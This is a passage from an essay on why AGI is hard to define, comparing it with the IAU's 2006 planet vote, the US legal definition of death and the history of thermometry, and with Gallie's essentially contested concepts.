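The vote was less decisive than the IAU (2006) suggested when it announced that the definition had passed "with a great majority". Nobody counted the votes. Metzger and colleagues found that some witnesses remembered a split of about two to one, while another remembered a margin of about six votes. They may have been thinking of different votes, because members voted on two related motions the same afternoon. They put Pluto in a new class of objects by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions, and rejected a name for the class by 186 to 183. The 411 people who voted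 or abstained on the new class were about 4 per cent of the IAU's members. Few were planetary geologists, many of whom don't belong to the IAU. The IAU's rules required members to submit scientific motions six months ahead, which would have given absent scientists time to object.

Within five days, more than 300 planetary scientists and astronomers had signed a petition saying that they would not use the definition. The Space Review published a defence of the vote, pointing out that almost all the signatories worked in the United States and that teachers had adapted quickly. The IAU's president at the time acknowledged that no national or international law could enforce its decisions (Ekers, 2006, *IAU Planet Definition Committee*). The vote changed the textbooks, but a 2018 paper found that planetary scientists still weren't using the definition (cited in Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet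 again sounds simple. It isn't*).

Their main objection concerns the condition about clearing an orbit. Alan Stern, who leads NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, told Pearson that Earth itself would fail if you moved it to the outer Solar System, so identical objects can be planets or not depending on their "ZIP code". Jean-Luc Margot's *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015) allows a rough check. For a body orbiting the Sun, Margot's score is

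807 × *m* / *a*^(9/8)

where *m* is its mass compared with Earth's and *a* is its distance from the Sun compared with Earth's. A body that scores above 1 can clear its orbit. At Pluto's distance, Earth would score about 13 and still pass. But Mercury would score 0.7 and fail, so Stern is right that location can decide the matter.

Margot's scores also show why the definition works as well as it does, even though "cleared" is vague and asteroids still travel near the orbits of Earth and Jupiter. Mars, the lowest-scoring of the eight planets, gets about 54, while Ceres, the highest-scoring dwarf planet, gets 0.04. There are no borderline cases between them, so almost any reasonable reading of "cleared" gives the same eight planets. AI models have no such gap, because companies release new ones every few weeks, many only a little better than the last. Wherever a committee drew the line for AGI,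 there would soon be models just above and just below it.

The planet definition also leaves out the roughly 6,000 known planets of other stars, because it mentions only the Sun. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) explains that the IAU adopted a separate working definition for those planets in 2018, but that astronomers have since found worlds that fit neither definition. One is a near-Jupiter-sized object that orbits a brown dwarf (a body between a planet and a star), and the brown dwarf itself orbits a star.

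Stern would call any object a planet if it is massive enough to be round but not to ignite as a star. That would give the Solar System more than 100 planets, including the Moon. Brown (2026), in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet*, replies that the Moon obviously isn't a planet, and that anyone who agrees has accepted that orbits matter. Metzger and colleagues, who include Stern, answer that Galileo called Jupiter's moons planets and that astronomers kept classing moons as planets until the 1920s. In Carnap's terms, Brown cares more about similarity to ordinary usage, and Stern about fruitfulness for geology. Both can continue their research without agreeing on a definition, just as botanists can call a green bean a fruit while grocers sell it as a vegetable.

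### Death: a line that hospitals needed

For most of history, people's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity stopped within minutes of one another, so it rarely mattered which one had to stop for a person to be dead. By the 1950s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had been destroyed. The old concept of death had always been vague about such patients, but none had existed before. Similarly, AGI became harder to define when machines acquired some human abilities without the others that people had expected to come with them.

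Transplants made the question more urgent. In December 1967 Christiaan Barnard performed the first human-to-human heart transplant. If a donor with a destroyed brain was still alive, a surgeon who removed the heart would be killing the donor, but if doctors waited too long, the heart would be useless.

In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. The committee cited the burden these patients placed on families and hospitals, and the controversy that outdated criteria could cause over obtaining organs for transplant. The patient had to be unresponsive even to intense pain, make no movements, have no reflexes, and fail to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity could help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to rule out hypothermia and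 sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. This was a clear operational definition, but the committee said little about why a patient who met it was already dead rather than certain to die.

American states then passed laws with different wording, which caused "substantial confusion", according to the *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981). Lawyers, doctors and a presidential commission agreed on a model law for every state to adopt, the *Uniform Determination of Death Act*. Under the Act, a person is dead after irreversible cessation of either "circulatory and respiratory functions" or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The drafters expected doctors to keep using the heart-and-lung criterion in the overwhelming majority of cases, and to need the brain criterion only when machines made the heart-and-lung one unusable. The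 new definition therefore changed whether a person counted as dead in very few cases, which is what Carnap meant by similarity.

The Act also specified which functions must stop before a person is legally dead, but sensibly left doctors to choose the tests according to accepted medical standards. Doctors can therefore improve the tests without asking a legislature to redefine death. By contrast, AI laws that use a fixed amount of training compute write the measurement into the law.

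Even so, the argument about death continues. Some patients who meet the usual tests for brain death still produce a hormone that controls the body's water balance, so they have not lost "all functions of the entire brain." The word "irreversible" is also disputed. When doctors withdraw life support from a donor and the heart stops, they typically wait only a few minutes before declaring death. They might be able to restart the heart, but have agreed not to try. The Uniform Law Commission's draft *Determination of Death Act* (2023) offered a choice between the old wording and a version that required "permanent" loss of a shorter list of functions. The commission paused its work later that year without choosing.

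A patient can be legally dead in one US state and alive in another. New Jersey bars doctors from declaring death by the brain criterion if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. In 2013 doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead by that criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she stayed on a ventilator and the law treated her as alive until 2018.

Hospitals nevertheless apply the line every day. They needed a rule about what to do next, even if people disagreed about when a life ends, and nearly everyone was better off with an imperfect rule than with none. Families and hospitals need to use the same line, because a family can hardly hold a funeral while the hospital continues treatment. There is less pressure to choose a single line for AGI, because a government can impose safety rules on a machine years before planning for mass unemployment.

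### Temperature: two centuries of correction

To check that a thermometer is accurate, you need to know the real temperature, which you can only measure with an accurate thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang explains how scientists escaped this circle without first finding anything they could be certain of.

People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings mostly rose when things felt hotter. But if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermometer gives one reading. People sensibly believed the thermometer, even though they had first trusted it because its readings mostly matched what they felt.

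Different thermometers were hard to compare, and *Do we know what the temperature is?* (2016) recounts that making exact copies of a standard one only partly helped. Scientists did better when they marked the scale at fixed points, such as the temperatures at which ice melts and water boils, but even these points needed correcting. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc used a thermometer based on the boiling point to show that water with its air carefully removed could reach 112 degrees before it boiled. A Royal Society committee therefore recommended placing the thermometer in the steam, whose temperature was steadier.

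Thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 could still disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water only 26. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared the types, without assuming that any was right, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different pressures. This was a good reason not to rely on mercury, though it didn't prove that air thermometers were right.

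Theory came later. William Thomson, who became Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that did not depend on any particular substance. In its final form, it used an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat *Q*₁ from something hot and gives up heat *Q*₂ to something cold. The ratio of their temperatures is

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *Q*₁ / *Q*₂

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives up 300, the hot object has four-thirds the temperature of the cold one. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how much real gases changed temperature when forced through a porous plug, then used the results to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, which the HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of an inquiry to correct it.

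AI researchers can use Regnault's method before anyone agrees on what AGI is, by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether a test still gives the same result. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed greatly with the harness, much as a mercury thermometer's reading changed with the type of glass. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI measurement still lacks the formal foundations that physics and psychology have.

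It is less clear that better measurements of AI would converge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that DeepMind's levels, the ability scores out of 100 and Chollet's learning efficiency are three different quantities rather than "three estimates of one quantity". This may be right, but people with three disagreeing thermometers couldn't have known at first whether they were measuring one thing or several. In one respect they were measuring several, because people had tended to confuse heat with temperature. Joseph Black showed in the eighteenth century that the two differ, since melting ice absorbs heat while its temperature stays the same. Researchers might likewise find that a machine's range of skills and its speed of learning will always be separate quantities. That would be progress, even if it meant that no single number could measure general intelligence.

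A successful theory of general intelligence would still not settle which systems count as AGI, which is what people most want to know. Thermodynamics lets us measure exactly how hot a bath is, but it doesn't set the temperature at which a bath becomes "hot". "AGI" is like "hot" in that somebody would have to choose where it begins, even with a perfect scale of general intelligence, and the best choice would depend on what the definition is for.

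### Concepts that people never stop disputing

Unlike "planet" and "temperature", AGI may be what Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, called an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use involves endless disputes about its proper use. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. He imagined a championship with no points or official judges, in which one team specialises in speed and another in accuracy. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. They can give good reasons, but no argument will settle the dispute.

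According to Gallie, people use an essentially contested concept to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders. The achievement may also change in ways nobody can predict, and each side knows that others use the word differently. AGI fits this description fairly well. People treat it as a prize, disagree about how much memory matters compared with reasoning, and revise their ideas of it as machines improve. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake these disagreements about value for technical questions.

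But Gallie saw that two groups might also argue endlessly because they had confused two different things. To exclude such disputes, he added two conditions. All sides must trace their use of the concept to an original example whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help them develop what was good in it. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, considers the shared example the key to the theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether AGI has such an example.

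The human mind is the obvious candidate for a shared example. Hassabis emphasises its greatest discoveries, Chollet its ability to learn from little experience, and Hendrycks and colleagues its range, much as Gallie's teams emphasise different aspects of bowling. Karnofsky's examples for "transformative AI", however, are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If one person says Astra isn't AGI because the economy has barely changed, and another says it is AGI because it learns new games quickly, they are using different concepts. So some of the disagreement about AGI may be over an essentially contested concept, while some is confusion that people can clear up by explaining what they mean.

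A long dispute doesn't prove that a concept is essentially contested. Astronomers have argued about "planet" for 20 years, yet Gallie doubted that any purely descriptive scientific concept could be essentially contested. An essentially contested concept can still have a fixed standard for a particular purpose. Football supporters may argue all summer about which team played best, but they know which one won the title because the clubs accepted the league's points system before the season began.

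### What AGI lacks

The three precedents suggest four conditions that make a definition easier to settle. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met them.

| Condition | Planet | Death (in the US) | Temperature | AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An accepted authority | the IAU, though many planetary scientists ignored it | state legislatures and courts | not at first | none |
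| A shared purpose | partly, since everyone needed names but studied different things | largely, since hospitals had to know how to treat patients | yes, to compare readings | no |
| A theory that unifies the measures | no | no | yes, eventually | not yet |
| Deciders without a stake | mostly, apart from professional and national pride | partly | mostly | rarely |

None of the precedents met all four conditions, so AGI doesn't have to either. Thermometry made great progress without an official body to decide which instrument was right, and American states adopted a legal definition of death without a theory that satisfied philosophers. But AGI is unusual because it falls short on all four.

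An authority would be the easiest to create. The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had authority over only two companies, but an international scientific society could vote on a definition for everyone. The IAU's experience suggests that the society should publish its proposal months before the vote and make sure that people who disagree can take part. Even then, its members would have to know what the definition was for. An investor wants to know what a machine will earn, a regulator what harm it could do, and a psychologist how its abilities compare with a person's. A vote could decide which of them gets to use the term, but they would still be asking different questions.

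Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, and some people have a stake even in Pluto. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told Congress in 2026 that he wanted to restore it as a planet, partly so that its American discoverer, Clyde Tombaugh, would get the credit he deserved. The stakes were higher in defining death, and one member of the Harvard committee, Joseph Murray, was a pioneer of kidney transplants. The committee recommended that doctors involved in a transplant should not declare the donor dead. A similar rule for AGI would bar a company's shareholders from deciding whether its machine qualified.

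*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes also examining the definition itself by asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a machine meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. A company's definition of AGI might be good, but the public has the same reason to be wary of it as of a safety standard written by the firm that has to obey it.

These precedents may make agreement look easier than it is, because people at least partly succeeded in each of them. Metzger and colleagues point out that biologists have been arguing about the definition of a species since the 1700s or earlier. Biologists have still learned a great deal about living things in that time, and officials can protect wildlife without waiting for them to agree. The US Endangered Species Act has its own definition of "species", which includes subspecies and some separate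 populations of the same animal.
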